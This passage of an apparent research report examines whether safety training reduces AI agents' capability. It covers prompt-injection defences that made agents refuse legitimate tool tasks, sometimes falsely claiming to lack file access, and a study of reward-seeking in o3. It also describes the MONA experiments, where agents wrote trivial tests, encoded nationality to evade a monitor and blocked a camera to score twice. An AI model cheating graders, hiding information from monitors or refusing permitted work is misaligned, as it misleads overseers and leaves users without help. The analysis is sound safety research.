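According to Li and Zhao, defenses like these reject more than 90% of attacks in ordinary single-prompt tests and wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests. When run as agents, the trained models failed at the first step on 46% to 77% of the tasks. The StruQ models mostly wrote commands that the harness couldn't read. The SecAlign models refused, in one case claiming to have no access to files although the prompt listed file tools. Li and Zhao also planted attack-like phrases in some of the tool results, but these can't explain the first-step failures, because the agents hadn't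 seen any tool results yet.

This is a gap between two kinds of short test, because grading a single step in an agent's harness would have revealed the problem immediately.

The models differed greatly after the first step. With SecAlign, each model produced about 54% as many valid first steps as it did without the defense. If every later step had caused the same proportional loss, and retries had never helped, each model would have finished only 3% to 5% as many runs over five or six steps, roughly the average length of an undefended run. Mistral actually finished 2% as many, and Llama-3 finished 74% as many.

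Llama-3 evidently recovered from many of its refusals when the harness prompted it to try again, while Mistral almost never did. In one example, the Mistral agent checked a bank balance correctly, then repeated the same refusal nine times in a row until it ran out of steps. The two models had nearly the same accuracy at the first step but very different results over whole runs, mostly because Llama-3 recovered more often.

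With StruQ, Llama-3 failed the first step on about three quarters of the tasks but finished only six fewer of the 97 tasks, a difference that could partly be chance. Its runs averaged 5.38 steps, up from 5.32. Wasting the first step in three quarters of the runs should have added more than that, so some runs may have ended early with a wrong answer.

The paper's abstract says that the training raised timeouts to 99%, compared with 13% for untrained models, but those two figures come from different models. SecAlign raised timeouts from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama-3 and from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral.

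Training models to resist planted instructions doesn't have to do this much damage. Meta's version of SecAlign took a valid first step on 94.8% of the tasks and finished 85.6% of them. When Li and Zhao labelled tool results as untrusted text, as Meta intended, it finished 89.7%. Meta's version is built on Llama 3.1, whereas the untrained model in the comparison is Llama 3, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the training, but Meta's scores do show that a model trained this way can still work as an agent.

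Li and Zhao also conclude that the training made models easier to attack. On a set of 289 attacks, Llama-3 refused 82.7% before training, 37.4% after StruQ and 26.7% after SecAlign. But they had selected 160 of those attacks because an untrained model refused them and a trained one didn't, so much of the fall comes from how the attacks were chosen. The set is useful for studying how the defenses fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they fail.

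Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the alignment tax comes from using the wrong method rather than from safety itself. Text can be harmful in itself, they say, but whether deleting a file is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which the model can't see in its input. Training the model to refuse suspicious actions therefore teaches it to react to words. They would rather enforce permissions outside the model.

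The argument fits the SecAlign results well. It is less convincing as a claim about all safety training, because a developer can write an agent's permissions into its prompt, and Meta's version of SecAlign seems to work without severely impairing the agent.

### A loss that the developer wanted

Some safety interventions are meant to reduce a capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. Anyone can download the model, and Moonshot didn't want to extend what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the full data and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

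In the test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the agent receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, for example in the Linux kernel. It succeeds if it makes the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. Maier gives no task length, but such work would probably take a skilled person hours or days. Moonshot had removed security material at two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

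The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts may hide part of the loss. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a single attempt would succeed 54% of the time without the cuts and 43% with them, a loss of about 12 points.

If the curve for these exploit tasks had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's, a fall from 90.5% to 81% would shorten the horizon by about 65%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the slope for these tasks. The released model still kept 48 of the 57 points that the unrestricted version had gained over K3, and Maier calls the reduction more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests.

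Counting those nine and a half points as part of an alignment tax would be misleading, because the intervention was meant to produce them. The loss of capability that matters to ordinary customers is any loss in other work, such as repairing software that has nothing to do with security. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3, according to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi site. But K3.1 Pro also had much more post-training, so we can't tell from its higher score whether the cuts reduced its general coding ability.

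### Whether the losses grow with task length

If small losses of per-step reliability compound, safety training that lowers performance slightly on short tasks should lower it much more on long ones. None of these studies shows that pattern, and none reports that a safety intervention changed a model's time horizon.

Li and Zhao provide the closest thing to a test of whether small per-step losses add up over long tasks, but their results don't fit that pattern. The loss was already very large at the first step. In three of the four comparisons with StruQ or SecAlign, the number of finished runs fell by a smaller proportion than the number of valid first steps. The exception was Mistral with SecAlign.

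They also break down the finished runs by number of steps, and find that almost none finished at step ten. That breakdown can't show how the loss depends on task length, because an agent that reaches the tenth step has usually run out of time, whatever the task, and a task that takes one agent two steps may take another ten. A proper test would group the tasks by something independent of the agent being tested, such as how long they take a person.

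Huang and colleagues' scores show no clear pattern either. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B lost ten points on the hard AIME24 problems and four on the easier MATH500. After training on DirectRefusal, it lost 27 points on AIME24 and 43 on MATH500. Harder maths problems usually need longer reasoning, but difficulty is only a rough measure of length.

These results are weak evidence against the prediction, because hardly any of the experiments could have confirmed it. A Mistral agent that fails to finish half of its tasks within ten steps can't complete long tasks anyway, so safety training can't lower its success rate on them. The predicted pattern should appear in agents that rarely make mistakes and can work for hundreds of steps, and most of the models in these studies are far less capable.

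Moonshot may be the best placed to run the experiment. It has two versions of a strong model, one with the security data and one without, and a benchmark of long coding tasks. Running both on that benchmark and on short coding tasks of the same kind would show whether removing the data unintentionally reduced coding performance and whether the loss grows with task length.

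## Why rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes lead to different errors on long tasks

Process-based supervision changes what an agent learns from every step of a task, so how much it reduces capability could depend heavily on how long the task is. It could also improve capability, because step-level rewards can teach a model which of its actions went wrong. But these rewards also limit the model to actions that a judge approves of.

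### Why developers might give up outcome rewards

Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to come before a high final score. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. A model might score well because it is trying to do what its developers intended, or because it works out what the grader checks and aims for that. If both earn the same score, developers can't use the score to strengthen only the one they want.

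A trait can spread during training without causing high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of the model's actions. An unrelated trait became more common when it happened to occur with good actions and rarer when it occurred with poor ones. The trait couldn't spread if none of the model's actions showed it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that aim at the grader's approval, which they call reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. They then tested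 the models on a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards whatever it believed the grader rewarded, from 33 to 86 points.

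The o3 result is strong evidence about one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after outcome-based training, and found no effect. The variety of training tasks might explain the difference, since more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test explanations like this one.

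Developers can't easily train reward-seeking away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims. A model may seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification while it pursues something else. Only the second kind of model is scheming, and Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't tell the two apart.

Under process-based supervision, a step earns reward only if the judge approves of it, whatever happens later. A long plan to fool the final check therefore earns nothing extra unless every step looks good to the judge. The model could still learn to please the judge, but it would have less to gain from strategies whose benefits only come many steps later.

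### One 100-step task under each method

Suppose an agent has to rebuild a company's monthly sales report, which takes 100 steps. At step 20 it writes a filter that accidentally removes refunds. At step 60 it compares a total with the bank records and notices the difference, then spends the next ten steps repairing the filter and redoing the affected tables. The final report is correct.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program compares the report with the right figures and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In a common version, the agent makes several attempts at the task, and every step of an attempt receives that attempt's reward minus the average across all the attempts. If half the attempts succeed, all 100 steps of this successful attempt receive +0.5, including the step that broke the report.

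With process-based supervision, a judge scores each step. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers may train a model to predict their judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes this approach in maths, where people checked every step of a solution and a second model learned to predict their judgments.

What the agent learns about its mistake depends on the judge's rule.

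| Steps | Outcome reward | Judge that marks everything after the first error as wrong | Judge that asks whether each step is a good choice at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19: sound work | +0.5 | Good | Good |
| 20: removes the refunds | +0.5 | Bad | Bad |
| 21–59: builds on faulty data | +0.5 | Bad | Good if the judge has missed the fault, otherwise bad |
| 60–70: finds and repairs the fault | +0.5 | Bad | Good |
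| 71–100: finishes the report | +0.5 | Bad | Good |

Rules based on the first error come from work on maths. *AutoPSV* (2024), a method for labelling steps automatically, sets its labels by the location of the first error. That is sensible for a proof, where nothing that rests on a false step is reliable. For an agent, marking everything after the error as wrong would also mark any repair as wrong, so the agent would have no reason to learn to make repairs.

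Outcome rewards reinforce a repair that helped the attempt succeed, but an agent can learn to repair its mistakes this way only if it sometimes tries to. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the model's earlier training text showed the switch, the model learned to make it in nine of ten training runs. When the switch was much rarer, outcome-based training reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. If carrying on usually succeeds, an agent that rarely goes back over its work could lose the habit in the same way.

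### Finding the step that mattered

Working out which steps caused a result is called credit assignment. With outcome rewards, the agent can learn that the filter was a mistake only by comparing many attempts. Suppose it makes this mistake in half of them, and succeeds 40% of the time with the mistake and 60% without it. If each attempt is scored against the 50% average, the faulty step receives +0.5 when the attempt succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, for an average of −0.1. The agent would need roughly 100 attempts containing the mistake to distinguish that average from chance. If the mistake lowered the success rate by only two percentage points, it would need about 10,000. A judge who recognised the mistake could mark it in a single attempt.

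The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. An agent with 99% step accuracy that never repairs its errors completes 37% of 100-step tasks. Eight attempts at one of these tasks will almost always include both successes and failures, which training can compare. On a 500-step task, the agent succeeds 0.7% of the time, and all eight attempts fail in about 95% of cases. When all eight fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, so no step receives any signal.

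In the research they survey, Chen and colleagues find that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by rewarding individual steps.

In theory, the disadvantage of outcome rewards is limited. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) includes a proof that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. Under that condition, the extra data that outcome supervision needs can't grow exponentially with the number of steps. But needing 100 or even 10,000 times as much data for a 100-step task would be consistent with the theorem, and either increase would matter in practice.

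The same paper shows that a good reward for a step is its advantage, meaning how much the step raises or lowers the expected final result. *AutoPSV* similarly trains a model on final results to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and treats a large enough drop in that estimate as an error. In the sales report, the estimate should fall at step 20 and recover after step 60.

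Rewards like these help with credit assignment but lose much of the safety benefit. If a trick at step 80 makes the final check more likely to pass, it raises the estimated chance of success and so earns a reward. To remove the incentive to fool the final grader, the judge has to decide whether a step is sensible and acceptable without learning from how such attempts turned out. Therefore, developers who want process-based supervision for safety can't simply adopt the step rewards that produce the most capable agent.

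### Learning from someone else's steps

A developer could use imitation learning, training the agent to copy every action in an expert's demonstrations rather than judging the agent's own steps. This gives the agent a signal at each step and lets people vet the actions before training, but the agent never trains on the situations that its own mistakes create.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much damage this can do. If the agent chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert reached, and each step costs at most 1, then the agent's expected cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε.

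The square comes from two effects of length. The agent has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake, it is in unfamiliar situations and may get every remaining step wrong, which is T/2 steps on average. If it does, the expected total is about T²ε/2 wrong steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, that would be about 5 wrong steps on a 100-step task and about 19 on a 200-step task.

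Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent attempts the task, and the expert provides the action they would have chosen in each situation the agent reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the agent and repeats the process. With enough rounds and enough data, the extra cost is at most about

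u × T × ε.

Here ε is the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after.

The improvement from T² to T requires an expert available in whatever situations the agent gets into, a model that can learn the right actions there, and mistakes that are recoverable. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But after an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for copying demonstrations.

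These formulas add up costs over all the steps. If a task is scored only as a pass or a fail, each attempt can fail only once, so the extra failure rate from copying is at most about Tε, much as in the simple formula p^n. Practising on its own mistakes can still help the agent. If an expert could rescue the task at least 90% of the time after any wrong action, u would be 0.1, and the limit on extra failures would fall to a tenth of Tε.

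### When copying works as well

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that copying demonstrations doesn't have to suffer from the T² problem. Their result requires three things:

1. The developer trains with logarithmic loss, which penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. This is how developers ordinarily train language models to predict text.
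2. The model is able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
3. The same parameters choose the action at every step, as they do in a language model.

If the expert also always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's expected shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of different policies that the model could represent and n is the number of demonstrations. T doesn't appear in this formula. If each step can earn one point, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². On a task that passes or fails, R is 1 and the limit doesn't grow with length at all, as long as longer tasks don't require a more complicated model.

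The proof relies on the fact that the agent and the expert go through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever one is acting, so errors in unfamiliar situations don't increase it.

The shortfall grew with the length of the task when a model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require more complicated behaviour. It did not grow significantly in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

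Task length can also matter if the model can't represent the expert exactly. If even the best version of the model gets a fixed share of steps wrong, more demonstrations won't remove those errors, and they can accumulate over the task. This could easily happen to an agent that copies people who know things it doesn't. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake in it is easy to correct in the second. An agent that practises on its own mistakes learns this task quickly, while one that only copies demonstrations needs far more data.

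None of these theorems compares process-based supervision with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains the agent on its own attempts, and so does process-based supervision if the judge scores the agent's own steps. The T² risk arises when a developer trains an agent only on approved steps from other people's work.

### Errors that come from the judge

A judge's random errors mostly cancel out over many attempts, but consistent errors persist because the agent learns them. Suppose the judge always approves of using last year's exchange rate, and the agent does this once in every 500 steps. If this mistake ruins the task, the agent's 50% step horizon can't exceed 346 steps, even if it makes no other mistakes. A check of the final report might have caught the mistake, allowing training to remove it.

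Like the needless refusals described earlier, a blind spot in the judge does more harm to a better agent. A judge that seems good enough in an experiment with a weak agent could therefore badly limit a strong one.

Judges can also reject good steps. The quickest way to fix a damaged table may be to delete it and rebuild it from the original records, but a judge that sees only the deletion might penalise that step. The agent would then learn to use slower methods that the judge can follow. This limit is intentional for safety, since an action that nobody understands could be part of a harmful plan. But it will rule out more useful methods as agents become more skilled than their judges.

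Final graders can also miss failures. If the grading program checks only the total at the bottom of the sales report, an agent that finds the expected total in a file can copy it and skip the work. Outcome-based training would then reinforce every step that led to the copied figure. A step judge would probably penalize the copying, so process-based supervision could make the agent better at the real task while lowering its score on the flawed check.

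Chen and colleagues warn that the step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, the evaluation would not reveal mistakes in how steps are judged. To measure how much safety training reduces capability, developers need final results confirmed by a separate, reliable check.

### What decides whether the cost is positive

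Step rewards could make an agent more accurate at each step but less able to complete long tasks. Suppose an agent trained on outcomes makes errors on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of them, which leaves one fatal error per thousand steps. Suppose also that step rewards would halve its error rate to 0.5%. The table gives the agent's step horizon at this lower error rate for different recovery rates.

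| Training | Error rate | Recovery rate | Fatal errors per 1,000 steps | 50% step horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 1% | 90% | 1.0 | 693 |
| Process-based, repairs as before | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5 | 1,386 |
| Process-based, fewer repairs | 0.5% | 80% | 1.0 | 693 |
| Process-based, far fewer repairs | 0.5% | 70% | 1.5 | 462 |

Process-based supervision improves capability here if the recovery rate stays above 80%, and reduces it if the rate falls below that. The judge's ability to reward repairs could therefore matter as much as its ability to recognise good first attempts.

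Step rewards should help most when the agent rarely completes the task, because it then learns very little from outcome rewards. They are more likely to hurt performance when the agent already succeeds fairly often, a program can check the result reliably, and good solutions are hard for a judge to follow. Much of the software work that leading agents do meets these three conditions.

For work such as designing evaluations or writing a research plan, no program can check the result, so even an outcome reward depends on a grader's judgment. Switching to step rewards would give up less there than in software, because the grader of the final result could be as mistaken as a grader of the steps.

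## Experiments comparing step-level supervision with outcome-based training

Researchers have compared step rewards with outcome rewards since 2022, first on maths problems and later on agent tasks. Most of the agent studies add step rewards to an outcome reward to make the agent more capable. The safety proposal instead stops later results from rewarding earlier steps. Researchers have tested it only on two-step tasks and in a small simulated grid.

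### Maths problems in 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often a model's final answer was wrong (final-answer error) and how often its written reasoning was wrong (trace error). Training on final answers alone gave about the same final-answer error as training on judgments of each step, and needed fewer human labels. Low trace error required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. They recommend outcome feedback where results can be evaluated reliably and completely, and step feedback elsewhere.

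On these short problems, step feedback required extra labels but reduced accuracy little, if at all. Although the study didn't test this, lower trace error might matter more for agents, because a faulty step that leaves the answer to a word problem correct could still ruin a task of several hundred steps.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems from the MATH dataset. They trained some models to judge solutions using labels for every step, and others using only final answers. Chen and colleagues report that the judges trained on steps did significantly better, but that training the best one took 800,000 human labels. Those labels cover about 75,000 solutions, according to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so each solution has about 11 labeled steps on average. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained with the step-level judge would solve more problems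 than one trained on outcomes.

### The move to outcome rewards

No agent developer can afford 800,000 labels for each kind of task, but having a program check a maths answer or run a software test costs almost nothing. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that the major model families made reinforcement learning on checkable results a default part of training after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in early 2025. Its reward-hacking experiments use models from late 2024 because newer ones have already been through such training.

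The same problem arises when measuring how much performance an agent loses without outcome rewards. If both versions of the agent start from a current model, the version trained with step-level supervision keeps whatever the model had already learned from outcome rewards. The comparison would then understate the loss from never using them.

Some evidence suggests that outcome-based training increases reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the grading substantially more often on the same multi-step tool-use tasks. This is only one pair of models, but their similarity rules out many other explanations.

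### Adding step rewards or replacing outcome rewards

"Process supervision" has two meanings. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), the Google DeepMind researcher says that the term once often meant the safety proposal, but now typically means rewarding each step while still training the model to maximise the sum of those rewards.

| | Step rewards added | Outcome rewards replaced |
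|---|---|---|
| What trains an early step | Its own score and everything that comes later | Its own score only |
| Main purpose | Capability | Safety |
| Does a trick that pays off 50 steps later earn a reward? | Yes | Only if the overseer approves of the early steps |
| Where researchers have tested it | Maths, coding, database queries, computer use, text games | Two-step language tasks and a small grid |

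*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gives a simple formula for adding. If o is the final result and r₁ to r_m are m separate judgments of a step, then

reward for the step = o + (r₁ + … + r_m) / m.

The judge's input is the agent's action and the environment's response. The earlier RLAnything (Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined step and outcome rewards in the same way. According to *OpenClaw-RL*, the combination consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that combine them, including one for database queries and one that uses step scores only to rank the correct answers.

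Another option is to reward each step by the change in some measure of progress. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the same total whatever route the agent takes, so they speed up learning without changing which strategy is best. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) includes this as a way to add step rewards while preserving the best actions. But if fooling the final check earns the highest outcome reward, it remains the best strategy.

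Even step scores often come from outcomes. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), early methods learned step rewards from human or AI feedback, while many newer ones estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed from its current state. As explained earlier, such estimates reward a trick that makes the final check more likely to pass. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that designing accurate step rewards takes expertise, and that every extra component gives the model something new to exploit.

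### What agents gain from added step rewards

Step rewards should help most on long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) finds that the number of attempts needed to reach a given pass rate grows exponentially with the length of the task. One simulated task took more than 12 million attempts to produce a single success. This is compatible with the theorem that outcome rewards need only polynomially more data, because the theorem assumes the data already cover the relevant situations.

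The paper's remedy is to divide a task at "reasoning points", intermediate results that contain everything the agent needs for the rest of the work. A language model can extract these points from a human solution. The method falls somewhere between imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on how the developer sets the points. The experiments use number puzzles, matrix manipulation and synthetic maths problems, which isolate the effect of length but are very different from real agent work.

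The best way to reward steps may also depend on model size. Chen and colleagues summarise a study of tool-using agents in which smaller models did better with staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, dense rewards.

These results make it plausible that adding step rewards improves agents' capabilities, at least on tasks where they rarely succeed. The results don't transfer to the safety proposal, because the agents also learned from the final result.

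### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the safety proposal. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because it improves each step without regard to later rewards, but the overseer who scores the step considers its likely later effects.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the quantity that trains step i is

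r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this sum with

immediate reward at step i + approval of step i.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgments, or a research team that takes weeks to decide, but it must not base its approval on what happened after the action. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step makes sense to the overseer when the agent takes it.

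Under MONA, the last step of a task can still receive a reward for the result, but that reward doesn't train earlier steps.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which the developer grades with the agent's own tests. A judge scores thorough tests at 1.0 and trivial ones at 0.9, and the total reward is a tenth of that score plus the share of tests the program passes. If the program would pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, the total is 0.70 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the judge's part of the reward at the first step, which is 0.10 for thorough tests and 0.09 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests. This works even if the judge doesn't recognise the trick, as long as it scores thorough tests slightly higher.

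### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues built two language environments for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps each, and a grid environment for much simpler agents. In the language environments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, so any difference between them came from whether rewards from later steps were also used to train earlier ones.

The coding environment works like the example above. A language model scored the agent's tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The researchers had told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve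 it.

In the loan environment, the agent first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. The data are biased so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in its wording, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

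The third environment is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. The agent learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA.

When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise several steps ahead to do the task well, but the trick came back if it looked too far ahead. Lindner recalls a safe range of roughly five to 15 steps in one such setting. A worse overseer narrows this range, because the agent has to plan further ahead to make up for bad advice.

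### What MONA gave up

In all three environments, agents given ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than agents trained with MONA, but most or all of the difference came from cheating. The experiments therefore show that MONA can remove a multi-step trick, but they barely test how much it might reduce an agent's ability to do long tasks without cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it beforehand. The researchers consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

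The MONA paper also proves two results about the method's effect on performance. If the approval reflects perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval correctly estimates how well a given expert would do from each position, the agent earns at least as much reward as that expert on average. MONA can therefore outperform the expert, which perfect imitation can't do, but the proof doesn't establish by how much.

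Lindner is optimistic about the size of this improvement because judging a research proposal is much easier than coming up with one. The host, Daniel Filan, is more sceptical. He points out that trivial tests are also correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give MONA no reason to avoid them. Lindner replies that the actual judge seems to have slightly favoured thorough tests, as a person would, and that the team didn't run a version without that preference.

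Filan also asks why MONA's loan summaries were useful, since nothing rewarded the agent for including the relevant facts. Lindner answers that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He would expect performance to drop if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short. Agents on long tasks often have to decide what to write down for later, so the drop could be much larger for them than in the experiments.

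MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the coding environment, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, so the researchers penalised long programs to discourage this.

### When approval comes from results or from a learned judge

A developer might automate approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in their loan experiment, and the cheating came back. The agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed model detected it, though no one had intended it to. Developers using MONA therefore can't use many of the easiest ways to score steps.

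*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from learned judges in the grid. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
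| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from results that the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The bottom row is weak evidence of a large capability cost, because that agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. The 0% is also weak evidence of safety, since, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, the agent might have become capable or started cheating.

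### How well models judge an agent's steps

Learned judges have to recognise good steps reliably if they are to provide approval on long tasks. Fan and colleagues' benchmark, AgentProcessBench, tests this with 1,000 agent runs on web research, tool use and customer service. Human experts labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two experts working separately agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

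After an error, every step that depends on it counts as harmful until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The correction counts as helpful, so a judge trained on these labels would reward repairs, unlike one that marks every step after the first error as wrong.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, models' agreement on steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points and their accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22. The runs in these datasets are still short, averaging 8.5 steps, and even in the customer-service tasks fewer than 30% reach 16.

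The two models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely rated too many steps as helpful and had the most trouble with neutral steps. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to produce steps that only look useful. But training a model on 800 of the labelled runs raised its agreement with the experts on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

The benchmark may also make the overseer's job look easier than it would be under MONA. The judges saw the complete run and were told to ignore hindsight, while a MONA overseer has to score an action without seeing its later results. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only afterwards, for example when the agent uses a document it found earlier.

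They also used the judges to choose the best of eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of research questions. This allows a small comparison between adding step scores to outcome scores and replacing outcome scores with step scores.

| Judge | Judged result only | Share of helpful steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
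| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Combining step scores with the judged result beat the judged result alone in every row. With the three better judges, step scores alone did slightly worse than the judged result. The percentages all fit a set of 53 tasks, so that difference is one task, and the largest gain from combining the two in those three rows is four tasks. The judges estimated whether each attempt had succeeded, so a reliable final check would probably improve the results in the outcome column. These results come from choosing among finished attempts, which is much easier than training an agent to produce better ones.

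### What the experiments imply for the time horizon

None of these experiments gives a ratio between the time horizons of an agent trained with MONA and one trained on outcomes. Two-step tasks are too short to show a loss that builds up over hundreds of steps, and the agents that improved with added step rewards were still trained on the outcome reward too. Lindner says the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but didn't, partly because reinforcement learning on long agent tasks was much harder when the project began.

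The cost probably depends on how much work the agent does between approvals. Lindner suggests making these stretches as long as possible without giving the model a chance to cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. A developer might let an agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of training it on the result of a day's work.

Suppose an agent makes one fatal error per thousand actions, and 80% of these errors show up within the hour. Training on hourly results could still remove those errors as effectively as before. The other 20% surface later, so avoiding them depends on the overseer's foresight. The table uses the simple step-horizon formula and assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months.

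| Errors that surface later | Fatal errors per 1,000 actions | 50% step horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 0.9 | 770 | −0.5 months |
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 693 | None |
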